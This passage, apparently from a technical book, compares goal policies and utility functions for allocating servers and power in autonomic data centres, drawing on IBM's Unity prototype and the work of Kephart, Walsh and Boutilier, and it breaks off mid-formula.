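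The operator might decide that trading's score is 1 up to 30 ms and falls in a straight line to 0 at 60 ms. The batch jobs score 1 if they have a server and 0 if they don't. She gives trading a weight of 0.75 and the batch jobs 0.25. Between 134 and 200 requests a second, giving trading all three servers gives a total of 0.75. Giving it two gives 0.25 plus 0.75 times trading's score, which is better as long as that score is above two thirds. The score falls to two thirds at 40 ms, or 150 requests a second. Beyond that, trading gets the last server.

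Someone who dislikes this result can trace it to the weights and change them. Haddawy and Hanks interpret the ratio of two weights as how much of one goal the planner should give up for the other. At 50 requests a second, a small extra weight on batch servers would also settle the choice in favour of one server for trading.

The same approach works for deadlines. In another of their examples, a warehouse wants tomatoes from 8 a.m., values them equally until noon, and values them less each hour after that until midnight. Each hourly delivery up to noon gets a weight of 1/10, and the weights then fall from 12/156 at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight. A full load at 6 p.m. has a weight of 7/156, a little under half that of a full load in the morning. An operator could grade late backups the same way, whereas under an ordinary goal a backup five minutes late would count the same as one that never ran.

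However, the operator must supply scales and weights, and the method works only if the value of meeting one goal does not depend on how far the system meets the others. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that must be both fueled and loaded by 7 a.m. Neither is much use alone, so they treat the pair as a single goal with interacting parts. Similarly, if trading can't work without both a web server and a database, the operator has to write one goal for the pair instead of scoring them separately and adding up the results.

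## The case for utility functions

Haddawy and Hanks put weights on separate goals. A utility function ranks every state, including those that a goal policy treats as equally good or equally bad. Suppose the operator with three servers decides that trading is worth 1,000 points when it responds in 30 ms or less and zero when it is slower, and that each server left to the batch jobs is worth 100 points. The arbiter adds these values and picks the allocation with the highest total.

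At 120 requests a second, two trading servers respond in 25 ms and earn 1,000 points, and the remaining batch server earns 100, for a total of 1,100. Three trading servers also earn 1,000 points but leave no server for batch jobs. One trading server is overloaded and earns nothing, so the total is the 200 points from the two batch servers.

| Servers for trading | Servers for batch jobs | Total at D = 50 | Total at D = 120 | Total at D = 190 |
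|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At 190 requests a second, no allocation met both of the operator's goals, and the arbiter had no basis for choosing. With utility functions, it assigns all three servers to trading, giving up 100 points of batch work to keep 1,000 from trading. The operator settled that conflict when she chose the two numbers, so nobody has to consult her when it arises.

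At 50 requests a second, either one or two trading servers met both goals, and the allocation depended on what had happened earlier in the day. With the utility function, the arbiter always returns the second server, because doing so scores 1,200 points instead of 1,100. This is the "drive towards further improvement" that Walsh and colleagues found missing from goal policies. But it applies only to improvements that earn points. Trading earns the same 1,000 points at 12 ms as at 29 ms, so the arbiter will never act solely to make it faster.

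The function's value also drops abruptly at 30 ms, so the system can still stop the batch jobs because trading's delay is less than a millisecond over that limit, as it did when the operator ranked trading first. She can remove the abrupt drop by using the sloping score from her weighted goals, so that trading's value falls steadily from 1,000 points at 30 ms to 0 at 60 ms. A batch server is then worth as much as avoiding 3 ms of extra delay, and the batch jobs keep their servers until demand passes about 139 requests a second.

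### From service level to utility

Other researchers had already used utility to allocate computers. Walsh and colleagues cite a 1968 proposal by Sutherland for a futures market in which users would bid for computer time. In that scheme and several later ones, people had to put a value on the computing resources. Walsh and colleagues object that operators and customers care about response times and throughput, and shouldn't have to know what a server is worth. Their design therefore calculates the value of a server from the value of a service level.

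The starting point is the service-level utility function,

U(S, D)

where S is the service level, D is the demand, and U is the resulting value in points or dollars. Either S or D can be a list, with one entry for each class of customer. Demand appears because the same response time may be worth more when more customers are waiting. The operator can write U herself or take it from a contract that sets payments and penalties.

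A manager can't set S directly. It can only change its control settings C, such as buffer sizes or the priority of one class of request, and work with the resources R it has been given. The performance model S(C, R, D) predicts the service level that follows. Putting the model inside the utility function gives U(S(C, R, D), D), the value of running with settings C. The manager then chooses

C* = argmax over C of U(S(C, R, D), D)

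"Argmax over C" means the value of C that makes the expression largest, with R and D held fixed.

Suppose a trading application has one server that completes 100 requests a second, and its Gold and Silver customer classes each send 20 requests a second. The only setting is the share of the server reserved for Gold. Each class behaves as if it had a slower server of its own, so Gold's response time in milliseconds is 1000 / (100 × share − 20). A Gold response time of 30 ms or less is worth 600 points, and a Silver response time of 60 ms or less is worth 400.

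| Share reserved for Gold | Gold response time | Silver response time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3 ms | 33.3 ms | 400 |
| 55% | 28.6 ms | 40 ms | 1,000 |
| 70% | 20 ms | 100 ms | 600 |

Of these three settings, C* is 55 percent. The operator stated only what each class of service was worth, and the manager calculated the share. Walsh and colleagues work through a similar case on paper, with 5, 10 or 15 servers, although their prototype could not yet tune settings this way.

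To ask for servers, the manager needs to know what other amounts of R would be worth. It calculates the resource-level utility,

Û(R) = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

Here "max" gives the highest value, whereas argmax gave the setting that produces it. Û(R) is therefore the highest utility the application could get from R if its manager chose the best settings. D′ is the demand the manager forecasts for the period until the next reallocation. The manager uses a forecast because a server takes minutes to move, and the allocation has to suit demand when the server arrives. The manager repeats the calculation for every R it might receive.

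The three-server example has no settings to choose. With a forecast of 120 requests a second and the original 30 ms cliff, trading's manager reports Û(1) = 0, Û(2) = 1,000 and Û(3) = 1,000.

### The arbiter's choice

Each application manager sends its Û to the resource arbiter, which chooses

R* = argmax over R of the sum of Ûᵢ(Rᵢ), with all the Rᵢ adding up to the resources available

The subscript i numbers the applications, Rᵢ is the amount that application i receives, and R* is the best complete allocation. For trading and the batch jobs, the sums are 200, 1,100 and 1,000, as calculated earlier.

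The arbiter handles only tables that relate the number of servers to value. Tesauro, Chess and colleagues (2004), in *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing*, describe the same design in Unity, IBM's prototype data centre, and stress that the arbiter needs no information about how an application works or what service it provides. Staff can therefore add a new kind of application without changing the arbiter. In Unity, one manager derived its table from response times, while the batch workload had fixed values of 0, 200, 300 and 350 for zero to three servers, so each extra server added less than the one before. The arbiter could compare the two tables directly, and in a 575-second run it moved servers between the two workloads as demand changed.

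The separation makes it harder for the operator to diagnose an allocation that looks wrong. The arbiter's data will show, for example, that trading valued a third server at zero, but not why. She has to go to trading's manager to find out whether the cause was the utility function, the model or the forecast.

The calculation can also require a lot of computation. Allocating many kinds of resource among many applications is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although standard optimization software handles many practical ones. Computing a complete Û can be slow too. In *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Das and colleagues explore having the arbiter and the managers negotiate without computing the whole table in advance.

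A more practical gap is that the equations ignore the value lost while a server is being moved. Suppose demand drifts between 130 and 136 requests a second. With the 30 ms cliff, the best number of trading servers alternates between two and three, and an arbiter that follows the equations exactly moves a server each time that number changes. The operator would see much the same back-and-forth that badly chosen thresholds caused in her rules. Walsh and colleagues list the value lost during a move as an open problem and expect it to complicate the model considerably.

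### Why utilities need a common unit

The sum makes sense only if every application measures value on the same scale. Suppose the owner of the trading application reports value in dollars and the owner of the batch jobs reports it in cents, so that a batch server worth 100 dollars is counted as 10,000. At 120 requests a second, the arbiter calculates a total value of 20,000 if trading gets one server, 11,000 if it gets two and 1,000 if it gets three, so it leaves trading with a single overloaded server. Multiplying all the functions by the same factor would not have changed the allocation, but multiplying only the batch function by 100 did. A department that exaggerates its numbers will get extra servers for the same reason.

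Goals and measurements have no such shared scale. Kephart contrasts two ways for an allocator and an application manager to exchange information. In the older way, the allocator requests an estimate of how often the application would miss its target with n servers, and the manager instead returns the processing power it needs, 300 million cycles a second. In the newer way, the allocator requests the value of n servers, and the manager can return one for any n. Kephart and Das (2007) describe in *Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions* how they built the newer exchange into two IBM products.

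Money is the usual common unit because contracts already use it. In *Business Objective Based Resource Management*, Aiber, Gilat and colleagues used it at IBM's Haifa laboratory to manage the resources of a stock-trading website. The site earned commissions and daily fees and paid penalties for slowness. It promised Platinum customers an average response time of 1 second and Gold customers 2 seconds. For each 1 percent deviation from these times, it paid $5.50 to a Platinum customer or $3.50 to a Gold one. An optimizer used a simulation model to search for the best division of network bandwidth among customers. When all customers had equal priority, the site's total income was −$475,376. After seven iterations, the optimizer had raised this to $179,088.

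The result shows that a single sum of money can guide even a technical setting such as bandwidth. But the optimizer was compared with a site that gave no customers priority, so the result doesn't show that it beat a competent operator. An operator who knew the penalties might have written a rule favouring Platinum customers in an afternoon.

Adding utilities also requires that the value of one application's service not depend on another's performance. Walsh and colleagues state this as an assumption, and weighted goals require it too.

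### Managers that worked against each other

A common scale is especially useful when separate managers control parts of the same machine. Vendors sell separate products for managing performance and power, and their aims conflict. A power manager would switch off an idle server, while a performance manager would keep it running as extra capacity.

In *Coordinating multiple autonomic managers to achieve specified power-performance tradeoffs*, Kephart, Chan and colleagues (2007) describe a failure they discovered by accident when they ran two managers on one server. The power manager slowed the processor's clock to keep consumption near a cap of 100 watts. The performance manager, an IBM product, limited how many requests the server handled at once, aiming to keep the processor 90 percent busy. The number of clients never changed, so both managers should have reached a steady state. Instead,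 processor use and clock frequency swung widely for the whole run.

The performance manager estimated how much processing each request needed by multiplying how busy the processor was by its clock frequency, and it assumed the full 3,000 MHz. If the clock was really running at 1,500 MHz, the estimate was twice what it should have been. The cycle then ran as follows:

1. The performance manager concluded that requests were expensive and let fewer in.
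2. The processor became less busy and used less power.
3. The power manager saw room under its cap and sped the clock up.
4. The performance manager's estimates fell, it let more requests in, and the cycle began again.

Sending the true clock frequency to the performance manager stopped the oscillation. Each manager had been working correctly, and an operator who read both policies would have found nothing wrong. A better utility function would not have helped without the frequency measurement.

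Kephart (2009), in *Multi-agent Approaches to Data Center Energy Management*, reports that researchers at Hewlett-Packard, like those at IBM, saw undesirable behaviour emerge from interacting managers. Kansal, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Semantic-less Coordination of Power Management and Application Performance*, warn that uncoordinated power controls can be unsafe as well as wasteful. They add that designing the controls jointly is often impossible because nobody can see into all the modules.

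Once the managers share the right measurements, they still need to know how much performance a watt is worth. Kephart and colleagues gave them a joint utility function,

U(response time, power) = U(response time) − ε × power

where ε (epsilon) is the value of one watt. In their tests, U(response time) was 1 up to a target of 1,000 ms and fell by 0.1 for every 100 ms beyond it. With ε = 0.01, saving 10 watts therefore justified running 100 ms over the target. With ε = 0.05, saving 2 watts was enough.

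Researchers first built a policy by hand from measurements of response time and power, which took about a week of experiments, and then had software learn similar policies from 12 hours of data. All the policies ran on one server for about 10 hours. With ε = 0.01, the handmade policy cut average power from 104.9 watts to 95.3 (9.2 percent), and the learned one cut it to 96.1 (8.4 percent). With ε = 0.05, a learned policy cut power by 11.6 percent but exceeded the response-time target much more often.

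At one point, the handmade policy used 97 watts and responded in about 900 ms, while the unmanaged server used 109 watts and responded in 350 ms. Kephart and colleagues call the policy strictly superior at that point, which is correct under the operator's utility function because both times meet the target. Users waited more than twice as long under the policy, but the operator had written the function on the assumption that delays within the target would not matter to them.

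Managers can share a utility function in several ways. In this experiment, the power manager did the optimizing, and the performance manager was unchanged except that it received the clock frequency. Kephart's 2009 slides add a coordinator that gets the expected response time with n servers on from one manager and the expected power use from the other, then picks the best n. *Systems and methods for coordinated management of power usage and runtime performance*, an IBM patent by Hanson, Kephart and colleagues (2012), describes a performance manager that requests servers and a power manager that grants or refuses them. The patent lists wear as one factor for the power manager to consider, since servers that go through more power cycles tend to fail sooner.

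### Switching servers off

IBM's researchers saved more power by switching off whole servers when demand was low than by slowing processors. In the experiment that Kephart presented in 2011, the utility of response time was 1 if the system met its service agreement and 0 if it did not. From this the manager subtracted power multiplied by a small weight. If the weight is small enough that the power saved by switching servers off is always worth less than 1, the manager will never break the agreement to save power, and will pick the lowest-power state that meets it.

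The researchers measured response time and power at different levels of demand and used the function to find the best number of servers for each level. They stored the answers in a table before the run, then replayed traffic recorded at a NASA website. The manager ran five servers in quiet periods and all nine at the peaks. Response times were a little higher than with all nine servers always on, but stayed well within the agreed limit.

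Kephart estimates an average power saving of 27 percent over a full week, extrapolating from measured savings of 21 percent over a Thursday and Friday and 45 percent on a Saturday. He reasoned that weekdays in the NASA data resemble each other and Sundays resemble Saturdays. The arithmetic is reasonable, since five days at 21 percent and two at 45 average just under 28, and weekends count for slightly less because they use less power. The saving depends heavily on the traffic, whose peak was about twice its average, and a site with steadier demand would save less.

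Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers*, describe in more detail a smaller experiment with the same kind of traffic. Three servers solved equations on request, and a fourth, which was always on, distributed the work. Power use fell by 20.1 percent on weekdays and 41.8 percent at weekends, which works out to 25.7 percent over a full week. The system met its 1,000 ms target in 574 of 576 one-minute intervals.

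Das and colleagues never switched off the servers in that experiment. They replayed four days of traffic in 9.6 hours, ten times the original speed, so a start-up of up to 10 minutes would have seemed to take up to 100. When the policy called for switching a server off, the performance manager stopped sending it work, and the power manager left it running but reported it as off and using 10 watts. When the server was needed again, the power manager reported a one-minute start-up, equivalent to 10 minutes at the original speed. The saving is therefore partly calculated, though the assumed delay was, if anything, cautious.

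Their utility function gave up to 1,000 points for fast responses, 500 for hitting the target exactly, and took away 1.2 points per watt. (The printed formula rises with response time, apparently because of a slip in a sign.) Before the run, software turned the function into a policy that anyone can read:

- below 17 clients, one server
- from 17 to 33 clients, two servers
- from 34 to 56 clients, three servers
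- above 57 clients, one server

The last line follows from the function, though it looks like a mistake. With that many clients, three servers respond in roughly the target time. This earns only about half the points for speed, and each extra client reduces them further. Those points no longer cover the cost of powering the second and third servers, so one server scores higher overall even though it earns almost nothing for speed. The line never took effect in the test, which never had more than 55 clients. An operator who read the list could delete the line, which would be harder if the manager maximized the function afresh each time.

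Kephart's larger system also relied on adjustments that were not part of the utility function. The manager used demand forecasts, kept a few more servers running than the table called for because servers take minutes to start, and followed rules of thumb to avoid switching them on and off too often.

These savings are measured against leaving every server on all the time. They show that software can act on a utility function and save a good deal of power without much harm to performance. They provide little evidence on whether utility functions do better than the alternatives, because a function that scores 1 or 0 for the agreement and adds a little for each watt saved amounts to a ranked goal of meeting the agreement first and then using as little power as possible. An operator could have stated that goal in a sentence and given it to the same planner.

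Another test, on moving work between servers, compared utility functions with each other. The managers gathered virtual machines (software versions of whole computers) onto fewer servers and switched off the rest. Kephart reports results for three functions. One always met the service agreements, one always maximized performance, and one accepted 10 percent worse performance for 10 percent less power. The largest power saving without a broken agreement was 65 percent. Steinder, Whalley and colleagues, who describe the test in *Coordinated management of power usage and runtime performance* (2008), say that administrators can adjust the trade-off through a few easily understood parameters.

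Kephart concluded that the choice of utility function significantly affected the results. The machines, software and possible actions were the same each time, so the outcome depended on whether the operator had chosen the function that matched what she wanted. His group had the same difficulty writing a function for energy and temperature in a data centre, and had to try several forms.

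## Whether operators can state what they value

The researchers who argued for utility functions expected operators to struggle with them. Walsh and colleagues called these functions the natural way to represent value but conceded that people would often find it difficult to express their utility for the parts of a large system. A year later, Kephart described utility functions as "difficult and awkward to specify". He thought they would not be truly useful until someone developed good interfaces and algorithms for preference elicitation, which means finding out a person's utility function by asking questions. By 2011 he had working prototypes, but he still listed elicitation among the key technologies needed.

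A mistake also does more damage in a utility function than in most rules. A wrong exchange rate between power and speed affects every decision in which the two compete, while a wrong threshold in a rule mainly affects what happens near that threshold. Kephart points out that high-level policies have more influence over a system than older, lower-level controls, so interfaces need to minimize specification errors.

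Contracts supply only some of the numbers an operator needs. Walsh and colleagues note that an operator may also value the data centre's reputation for good service, which contracts don't usually price. If operators don't state what they value, the system acts on its developers' preferences. Kephart's example is a database that tunes itself to answer as many queries as possible, whatever their type, although the business cares more about some queries than others.

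### The cooling function

Kephart's attempt to write a function for a data centre shows where the difficulty lies. Cooling can account for about half of a data centre's energy use, because operators tend to overcool. In Kephart's example, the administrator wants to use as little energy as possible while keeping every point in the room below a temperature limit, Tmax. One form his group tried multiplies two functions:

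U(E, T) = U_E(E) × U_T(T)

U_E, the value of the energy saved in dollars a year, is a price multiplied by E₀ − E, where E₀ is a baseline and E is actual consumption. (The slides give the difference as E − E₀, which would reward consumption, but their charts plot energy saved.) U_T has no unit. It is 1 if the temperature is below Tmax everywhere and 0 otherwise, so no saving can make up for overheating.

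Nobody can measure the temperature everywhere, so the administrator has to decide which readings count. Kephart lists three options: all the sensors, one representative sensor, or the hottest reading in a region. If all the sensors count, U_T is the product of one step function per sensor, so a single hot sensor makes U_T 0.

Kephart then checked the function against two cases. In case A, all ten sensors are above the limit, and in case B, only the tenth is. The function gives both a score of 0, yet Kephart says most administrators would prefer case B. He offers no survey, but few would probably disagree, since one hot sensor may mean a blocked vent and ten may mean that the cooling has failed.

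Scoring 0 whenever any sensor is above the limit also removes any reason to keep cooling when the limit can't be met. If a cooling unit breaks down on a hot afternoon and no fan speed can bring every sensor below the limit, turning the fans off scores 0, the same as running them at any speed.

The Unity prototype had a similar problem. Its trading application earned nearly 1,000 points for responding well within 30 ms and almost nothing for responding much more slowly. Walsh and colleagues report that during one surge in demand, even three servers were not enough to earn any points, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch workload and returned them to trading only after demand fell. This was the correct choice under the utility function, but a trading firm probably would not want to abandon its customers at the busiest moment. Nobody had specified in the function that a slow answer is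 better than none.

### Softening the limit

Kephart's repair was to replace each sensor's step with a gradual slope:

U_T,i = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Tmax − Tᵢ)))

Here Tᵢ is the reading of sensor i in degrees Fahrenheit, and α sets how steeply the score falls as the reading rises. With Kephart's value of α = 2, a sensor scores 0.98 at two degrees below the limit, 0.88 at one degree below, 0.5 at the limit and 0.12 at one degree above.

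Kephart used a limit of 80.6 °F in one test. With that limit, the product is about 0.12 if nine sensors read 75 °F and the tenth reads 81.6 °F, but about 0.0000000006 if all ten read 81.6 °F. The manager now strongly favours the case with one hot sensor, as an administrator would.

However, the slope adds preferences that the administrator may not have. Suppose the function uses one sensor, which reads exactly the limit. A one-degree drop raises the score from 0.5 to 0.88, so the manager will give up as much as 43 percent of the energy saving to achieve it. With α = 0.1, it would give up less than 5 percent. Most operators would have an opinion about that trade, even though few have one about α itself.

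The number of sensors matters too. Ten sensors that all read one degree below the limit have a product of 0.28, so the manager discounts the energy saving by 72 percent even though the whole room is within its limit. If the operator installs ten more sensors with the same reading, the product falls to 0.08, which changes the preferences she has stated.

Using only the hottest reading removes this effect, and Kephart appears to do this in the charts for the 80.6 °F test. But it brings back the original flaw, because the hottest reading is the same whether one sensor or ten are at 81.6 °F.

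Kephart's group also tried a two-sided slope, because the engineering society ASHRAE, whose guidelines many data centres follow, specifies a minimum temperature as well as a maximum. The one-sided function penalizes a very cold room only through its energy bill.

### Treating heat as a cost

The additive version drops the limit and counts heat as an expense:

U(E, T) = U_E(E) + U_T(T)

Both parts are now in dollars a year. A device that costs C dollars and lasts L years costs C/L a year, and heat shortens L. The temperature part is therefore the sum, over all devices, of

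Cᵢ × (1/L₀ − 1/L(Tᵢ))

where L₀ is the normal lifetime and L(Tᵢ) is the lifetime at the device's actual temperature. This form handles cases A and B without any adjustment, because ten overheated devices cost about ten times as much as one. The operator can also take the prices from invoices.

But the operator needs to know how heat affects a disk drive's lifetime, and Kephart found widely different reports. Seagate, which makes the drives, reported that a rise of 35 °C cuts a drive's life to a quarter. Google reported little degradation below 40 °C.

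An invented example shows how much this disagreement matters. A data centre has 1,000 drives that cost $200 each and last five years, so they cost $40,000 a year. Warmer air raises their temperature by 10 °C, to somewhere below 40 °C. If each degree shortens lifetime by the same proportion, the yearly cost rises to about $59,400 using Seagate's figure. The extra $19,400 is more than twice the $8,000 a year that Kephart's group expected to save on cooling energy in its test of the multiplicative function. If Google is right, the extra cost is close to zero. The operator knows that she values money, but she can't write the function because she doesn't know how much the warmer air will shorten the drives' lifetime.

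| Form of the function | One hot sensor or device compared with ten | What the operator accepts by using it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving × hard step for each sensor | Equally bad | No saving justifies overheating, and all overheating is the same |
| Saving × soft step for each sensor | One is much better | Adding sensors makes the manager more cautious |
| Saving × soft step for the hottest sensor | Equally bad if the hottest readings match | It does not matter how much of the room is hot |
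| Saving − cost of shorter equipment life | One costs about a tenth as much | A large enough saving justifies any temperature |

All four are reasonable readings of an instruction to save energy without overheating the equipment. Kephart mentions simple templates as one source of utility functions, and with a template the operator would not have to do the algebra. But the template's designer chooses the row, and the operator sets only the numbers in it.

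### Asking fewer questions

Preference elicitation is based on the idea that a manager can make a good choice with only enough of the utility function to rule out the bad ones. Boutilier and colleagues developed such a method for the resource arbiter, which queries each application's manager for its utility at a few chosen resource levels.

In the earlier example of three servers at 120 requests a second, the arbiter has been given a value of 100 points for each batch server and 1,000 for trading with all three servers. The values of trading with one server and with two are missing. The only assumption is that extra servers never reduce the value of trading, so each missing value lies between 0 and 1,000.

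The arbiter then works out how badly each allocation could turn out. If trading gets two servers and they prove worthless, the total is 100 points from the batch jobs, when giving trading all three would have earned 1,000. The difference, 900, is the regret. If trading gets all three, the worst possibility is that one would have been enough. The total is then 1,000 instead of 1,200, a regret of 200. In general, the maximum regret of an allocation a is

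MR(a) = max over a′ and u of [V(a′, u) − V(a, u)]

where V is the total value, a′ is any other allocation, and u is any set of utility functions that fits the answers so far. The arbiter picks the allocation with the smallest maximum regret, which here gives trading all three servers.

If 200 points is too much to risk, the arbiter asks trading's manager what two servers would be worth, and the manager answers 1,000.

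| Servers for trading | Maximum regret before the question | Maximum regret after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |

Two servers is now the best choice, and it is at most 100 points worse than the true optimum. The arbiter can stop there. If it also queries the value of one server, the answer is 0 and the regret falls to zero.

Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on simulated data centres with three and four managers, each serving two classes of customer. The arbiter started with four values from each manager, then asked each manager one question per round. The question concerned the middle of the range around either the current best allocation or the rival allocation against which it compared worst. In the sample runs, maximum regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions, and much faster than with random questions or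 a procedure that halved every range. It fell more slowly with four managers than with three. The arbiter's calculations became prohibitively long with more than four managers and more than 15 questions each.

Boutilier and colleagues also prove that for some utility functions no finite number of questions can bring the regret below half of the largest value at stake for any one manager. With n managers, the halving procedure reaches that level within 2n(n − 1) questions per manager, which is 12 for three managers and 24 for four. The functions that cause this limit jump from zero to full value at an unknown point, much like a contract that pays only for responses under 30 ms. The limit disappears if the arbiter allocates only whole servers, because it can then ask about every possible number of them.

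In *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing*, Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues (2005) developed a significantly faster algorithm. They also report new ways of choosing questions that find near-optimal allocations from very little utility information.

In both projects, the arbiter queried software managers, which can calculate their answers. The only difficulty is that each answer takes a lot of computing. The method therefore reduces computation but does not help the operator decide what the contract should pay for.

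### Putting the questions to people

The same mathematics can work when a person answers the questions. *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, applies it to problems such as configuring a product for a consumer whose preferences are only partly known. The person says whether a value is above some bound. An operator, for example, might have to say whether an hour of fast trading is worth more than $500. If the value lies between $0 and $1,000, five such answers narrow it to a range of about $31.

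Answering yes-or-no questions is easier than drawing a curve, but the guarantee holds only if every answer is true. Suppose an hour of fast trading is worth $450 to her, but she says yes when first asked whether it is worth $500. The method then searches only between $500 and $1,000. Even if she answers every later question correctly, it closes in on $500 while reporting ever smaller regret. A $50 error may not matter, but the method would report equally small regret after a larger one.

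Supercomputer users provide some evidence on how well people supply numbers to a scheduler. They estimate how long each job will run, and their estimates are notoriously inaccurate. At four installations, successful jobs used anything from a small part of the requested time to nearly all of it, with no share much more common than the others. When researchers offered a reward for accuracy, about half the users improved their estimates, but the overall average barely changed. Users could describe the value of a timely result in more detail than a simple priority allows. This is encouraging for utility functions, but the evidence is limited because a user's claim about a job's value can't be checked in the same way as an estimate of its running time.

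Stating priorities is harder when several people have a say. Quality attributes such as speed and cost are commonly combined in a weighted sum, and Wohlrab and Garlan (2021) argue in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* that the people affected need to help set the priorities. Suppose the owner of the trading application gives trading a weight of 0.9 and a batch server 0.1, while the owner of the batch jobs chooses 0.3 and 0.7. If trading's score slopes as it did in the earlier weighted goals, the batch jobs lose their last server when demand passes 140 requests a second under the first set of weights, but never lose it under the second. Averaging the weights gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the batch jobs then lose their last server at 160 requests a second, which neither owner wanted.

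Negotiation may work better than averaging. Researchers have built a tool that collects priorities and constraints from several people, detects conflicts, suggests ways to reach agreement and generates the utility function. They asked fourteen people to think aloud while using it, and studied how they negotiated, whether they understood the method and whether they liked it. These are sensible first questions, but they don't establish whether the weights are right, since people can understand and like a procedure that produces the wrong ones.

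Operators may also lack the knowledge to choose well. *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (2023) reports that people who express their preferences as utility functions are often unaware of the underlying tradeoffs. An operator who doesn't know that cutting the last 5 ms of response time takes an extra server can't sensibly say how much those 5 ms are worth to her.

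### Thresholds and targets are preferences too

Operators can misstate rules and goals too. The 30 ms in the operator's rule is also a judgement about what customers will tolerate, and she may have guessed it. Neither Walsh and colleagues nor Kephart measures how often people misstate a utility function or compares that with how often they misstate a threshold. Kephart's example of a badly stated policy is the rule about patching every four months. The claim that utility functions are harder to specify is plausible, but it rests on the experience of the researchers who built them.

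The policies differ in what happens when the operator leaves something out. Suppose demand reaches 250 requests a second. Even with all three servers, trading responds in 1000 / (100 − 83.3) = 60 ms. Rule A keeps adding servers while trading is slower than 30 ms, so trading ends up with all three. With the operator's two goals, no allocation is acceptable, so the result depends on what the arbiter's developers chose to do in that case. With the utility function that has a cliff at 30 ms, trading has zero utility however many servers it gets, so the arbiter gives the servers to the batch jobs, much as Unity's arbiter did.

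At 250 requests a second, the rule does best because the action it names happens to still make sense, though the operator who wrote it never considered that load either. At 135 requests a second, just past the limit, a utility function with a gentle slope still serves her better.

Operators can correct a misstated number if they notice it, and in Unity this took one change. During the experiment, the researchers moved the midpoint of the trading application's utility curve from 30 ms to 40 ms. The application's manager calculated that fewer servers would now give high utility, and the arbiter adjusted the allocation. The researchers could not use the system to determine whether 30 or 40 ms was right.

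An operator who would rather not write numbers can now have a language model draft a policy from a sentence of plain English. Suppose she types that trading should stay fast but the batch jobs shouldn't starve. The software could turn this into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, or of 0.6 and 0.4, and both would be faithful to her sentence. At 155 requests a second, the first pair stops the batch jobs and the second keeps them running. Checking the policy for syntax or logic errors would not reveal this difference, because her sentence doesn't specify what should happen at that level of demand. The software would have to ask her whether she would then rather have trading respond in 44 ms or have the batch jobs stop.

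## Whether operators can foresee what the manager will do

An operator who gets every number in her utility function right may still be unable to foresee how many servers the trading application will have this afternoon. The function ranks results, but the manager has to predict which result each action will bring. Its choice of action therefore also depends on the performance model, the demand forecast, the optimizer that searches for the best state, the utilities of the other applications, and any adjustments that developers made outside the function.

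### One function, many actions

In the three-server example, the utility function with a cliff at 30 ms gives trading 1,000 points if it responds within 30 ms and nothing if it is slower. Each batch server is worth 100 points. At 120 requests a second, trading gets two servers if the forecast is right. If the forecast is 140, two servers would respond in 33.3 ms, so the arbiter moves the last batch server to trading. If the forecast is 210, even three servers would take 33.3 ms. Trading is then worth nothing with any number of servers, so the arbiter gives all three to the batch jobs, although customers are still sending only 120 requests a second. Most people would expect a higher forecast to bring trading more servers, but it does so only up to 200 requests a second.

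An error in the performance model has the same effect. If trading's manager assumes that a server completes 85 requests a second when it really completes 100, the manager predicts 40 ms with two servers, and trading gets a third server that it doesn't need. If the manager assumes 70, it predicts 33.3 ms with three servers, and trading gets none.

The manager's action can also surprise operators when nothing is wrong. Kephart gives the example of a system that must both answer requests and back up its data. Its utility function depends on response time and on how much recent work a failure could wipe out. When demand rises 25-fold and the function stays the same, the best backup rate goes from 0.875 to 2.053 and the best amount of processing power from 2.49 to 8.58. Response time at these settings falls from about 100 to 89, though an operator could easily have guessed that heavier demand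 would slow responses.

Some factors that influence the manager's decisions do not appear in any utility function. In the power-saving experiment with NASA's web traffic, these included a forecast of demand five to ten minutes ahead and a few servers kept in reserve. An operator who calculated the best number of servers from the function and the current demand would often have got a different number from the one running.

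### 575 seconds in Unity

Walsh and colleagues describe a complete run of the Unity prototype with three servers, a simulated trading platform and a batch workload. The run had few of the complications above. The researchers had measured the trading application's response times beforehand, they held its control settings constant, and the forecaster returned the current demand. Software generated that demand by requesting the login page at a varying rate. For each request, the application displayed the current value of a random customer's holdings.

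Trading's utility followed a steep S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 30 ms, and the batch workload earned points for each server it held, on a much lower scale. The arbiter then moved the servers as follows:

| Stage of the run | Servers for trading | Servers for batch work |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand at the start | 1 | 2 |
| First rise in demand | 2 | 1 |
| Peak demand | 0 | 3 |
| Demand begins to fall | 3 | 0 |
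| Low demand again | 1 | 2 |

At the peak of demand, even three servers could not earn any points for trading, so its manager reported that no number of servers had any value. Once demand dropped, the value it reported for three servers jumped to nearly 1,000.

Walsh and colleagues present the run as a success. To foresee what happened at the peak, an operator would have had to consider three things together: the trading curve at slow response times, the measured response time of three servers under very heavy demand, and the value of three servers to the batch workload. None of them looks odd alone. Someone drawing the trading curve is thinking about which response times are good enough, and it seems natural to let the curve fall to zero for the rest.

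Twice during the run, trading's response time jumped briefly without any increase in demand. Walsh and colleagues traced the spikes to Java garbage collection, in which software pauses to clear unused memory. The spikes were too short to trigger a reallocation. This counts in the function's favour, because a rule that added a server whenever a single reading exceeded its threshold could have moved one for no benefit.

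After the researchers moved the midpoint of the curve to 40 ms, three servers were enough for the trading application to earn some points even at the next peak. A high enough peak would still bring the problem back.

### An overload, worked out

The same thing happens in the three-server example at 210 requests a second. Even with all three servers, trading responds in 33.3 ms, which is 3.3 ms over the limit. Under the cliff, that earns no points, so the arbiter gives all three servers to the batch jobs, which earn 300. Trading loses all three servers when its load rises from 200 to 201 requests a second.

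The obvious repair is to replace the cliff with a curve like Unity's. If RT is the response time in milliseconds, trading's value becomes

value = 1000 / (1 + e^((RT − 30)/w))

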